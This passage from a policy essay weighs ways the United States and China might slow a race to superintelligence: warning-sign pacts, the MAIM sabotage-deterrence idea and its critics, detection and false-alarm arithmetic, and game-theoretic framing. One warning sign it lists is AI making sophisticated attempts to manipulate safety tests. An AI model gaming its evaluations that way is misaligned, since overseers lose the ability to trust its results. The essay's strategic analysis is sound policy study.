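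A country gives up much more in a long slowdown, because if it slows down alone, it also loses ground to its rival. On 8 September Bessent said of the United States, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If he meant that literally, he was describing a case where parallel action no longer works.

Sheehan admits that his approach may not be enough. He defends it as a start that is possible now, when binding agreements probably are not, and as a foundation for something stronger. This argument is persuasive if there are years to build on that start, but less so to people like Amodei, who think the danger may be only months away.

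### A pact with warning signs

Wagman proposes that the two governments agree beforehand on when to slow or pause AI development, rather than negotiate how fast it should advance. The warning signs might include a rapid rise in how much AI research AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in a lab's use of compute. If such signs showed that the danger was growing faster than safeguards could be improved, specified kinds of development would slow or pause.

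If the two governments agreed to pause AI development only once certain warning signs appeared, neither would have to give up anything on the day it agreed, and sceptics could assume the pause would never be triggered. But both can guess that American labs would reach the warning signs first. Washington would resist a pact that required only the country that reached a sign to pause, because China could catch up while the Americans waited. Beijing would resist one that required both to pause at once, because it would freeze the American lead.

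Each side would also need to see evidence of the other's restraint. Amodei's plan to put independent evaluators inside labs could supply some of it, but Wagman points out that this doesn't let Washington see what is happening in Beijing, or the reverse. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

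Wagman used to chair a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering. The task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks treat those countries with more suspicion. This has pushed many governments to change their laws. But the task force has never listed the United States or China, and few countries could withstand the consequences of cutting either one off from chips or AI, so the penalty for breaking an AI pact would have to come mainly from the other superpower.

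### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed such a penalty in *Superintelligence Strategy*. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the effort, perhaps first by corrupting its training runs and in the extreme by bombing its data centres. A country that expected this would not try, much as neither nuclear power attacks under mutual assured destruction because the other could still destroy it. They therefore called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

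In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to several critics by arguing that countries would be tempted to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project in any case, and that clear warnings and agreed steps of escalation would make this less dangerous. They also think the threat of sabotage could lead to cooperation, because wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt that nobody could enforce.

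MAIM assumes that sole control of superintelligence would be decisive. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question this because the United States and China are only months apart in AI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects progress to come in many small steps and to reach some fields long before others, so no single moment would give one country control. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI that did all the research on its successors could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one.

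The saboteur must also be able to carry out the threat. Mazarr, of RAND, says neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that most labs have poor security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of chips. They may well be right that sabotage could delay a project, but stopping one for good would be much harder, and an attack on a nuclear power's territory could start a war. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

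Even a believable threat might not deter. Iskander Rehman and other RAND researchers objected that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. The earlier breakout formula, (T − C)/(T − R), gives the same result. If holding back is worth no more than a failed attempt, C equals R and the required chance of stopping a cheater is 100 percent. But holding back may also lead the rival to hold back, which lowers the required chance to 83 percent in the earlier example with T at 40. The threat therefore works better for enforcing a deal than for replacing one.

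Each side also has to know what would provoke an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says deterrence needs clear red lines that rivals can monitor, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* doubts that MAIM has any. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one, a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation with no human involvement. They add that vague lines can deter too. Washington has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no country has shut down the American power grid by hacking. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas a company can hand over its research to AI gradually, and outsiders may never notice when its human researchers stop making a difference.

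### Could anyone see a bid in time?

Jason Ross Arnold's main criticism of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), is that rivals can't reliably see each other's progress. Spies can watch chips and data centres but could miss a breakthrough that comes from a better algorithm. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior American officials and many leading developers, although both had good reason to be watching. Monitoring is also harder because the work is spread across many labs and sites. A spy close enough to measure a rival's progress may also be close enough to steal the technology, so each side will treat the other's monitoring as theft.

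Rapid AI progress could make all of this worse. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, warned that AI might improve itself to superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for a government to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest this would take months to years. That would leave a rival time for sabotage, but only if it noticed near the beginning.

False alarms may be an even bigger problem than missed detections. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that China begins a secret bid, and that American intelligence agencies would detect 90 percent of real bids but raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the years without one. An alarm would then be right only 27 percent of the time. If the United States attacked after every alarm, about three attacks in four would hit a country that had made no bid. If analysts demanded stronger evidence, they might cut false alarms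 to 1 percent but catch only 60 percent of real bids. Alarms would then be right 55 percent of the time, but a 60 percent chance of detection would be too low to deter a country in the example where deterrence required 83 percent.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility endangers any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't make MAIM's threat any more likely to work. They also want governments to verify where chips are and have AI inspect data centres. These measures would help a good deal if both sides accepted them, but neither has yet.

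Arnold describes how each side might decide to strike because it expected the other to strike first. Mazarr adds that MAIM gets nuclear deterrence backwards. He argues that the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas under MAIM each side must always be ready to do so. He would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, and make their infrastructure and societies hard to cripple. The promise would be as hard to enforce as any other, but better defences would help even if it were broken.

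### Which game each approach needs

If both governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would rather race alone than have both hold back, honest signals can't help because neither has good intentions to reveal. Each can still take the precautions it wants anyway, but such parallel action can't bring about a slowdown. A slowdown would require something that changes their incentives, such as a large deposit, Wagman's penalties or the threat of sabotage. Sabotage is the only one of these that a country can impose without its rival's consent, but it is also the most likely to start a war by mistake.

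In an assurance game, a costly signal can be enough to produce mutual restraint. The starting case in the earlier table required trust of 0.67 for restraint, so an American gesture that raised Beijing's trust from 0.6 to 0.7 would end the race. Parallel action might add a little trust, since visible precautions are some evidence that a government fears the same outcome. Preparing for sabotage could reduce trust. If Beijing found American hackers inside its data centres and its trust fell from 0.7 to 0.6, it would switch from restraint to racing.

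Leaders don't know which game they are in, so they might want to try several approaches at once, but some of these conflict. MAIM requires data centres to remain exposed to attack, whereas Mazarr would hide and disperse them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for AI infrastructure that can survive an attack. A country that dispersed its chips would have less reason to fear sabotage, but would find it harder to prove that none of them was being used for a secret training project.
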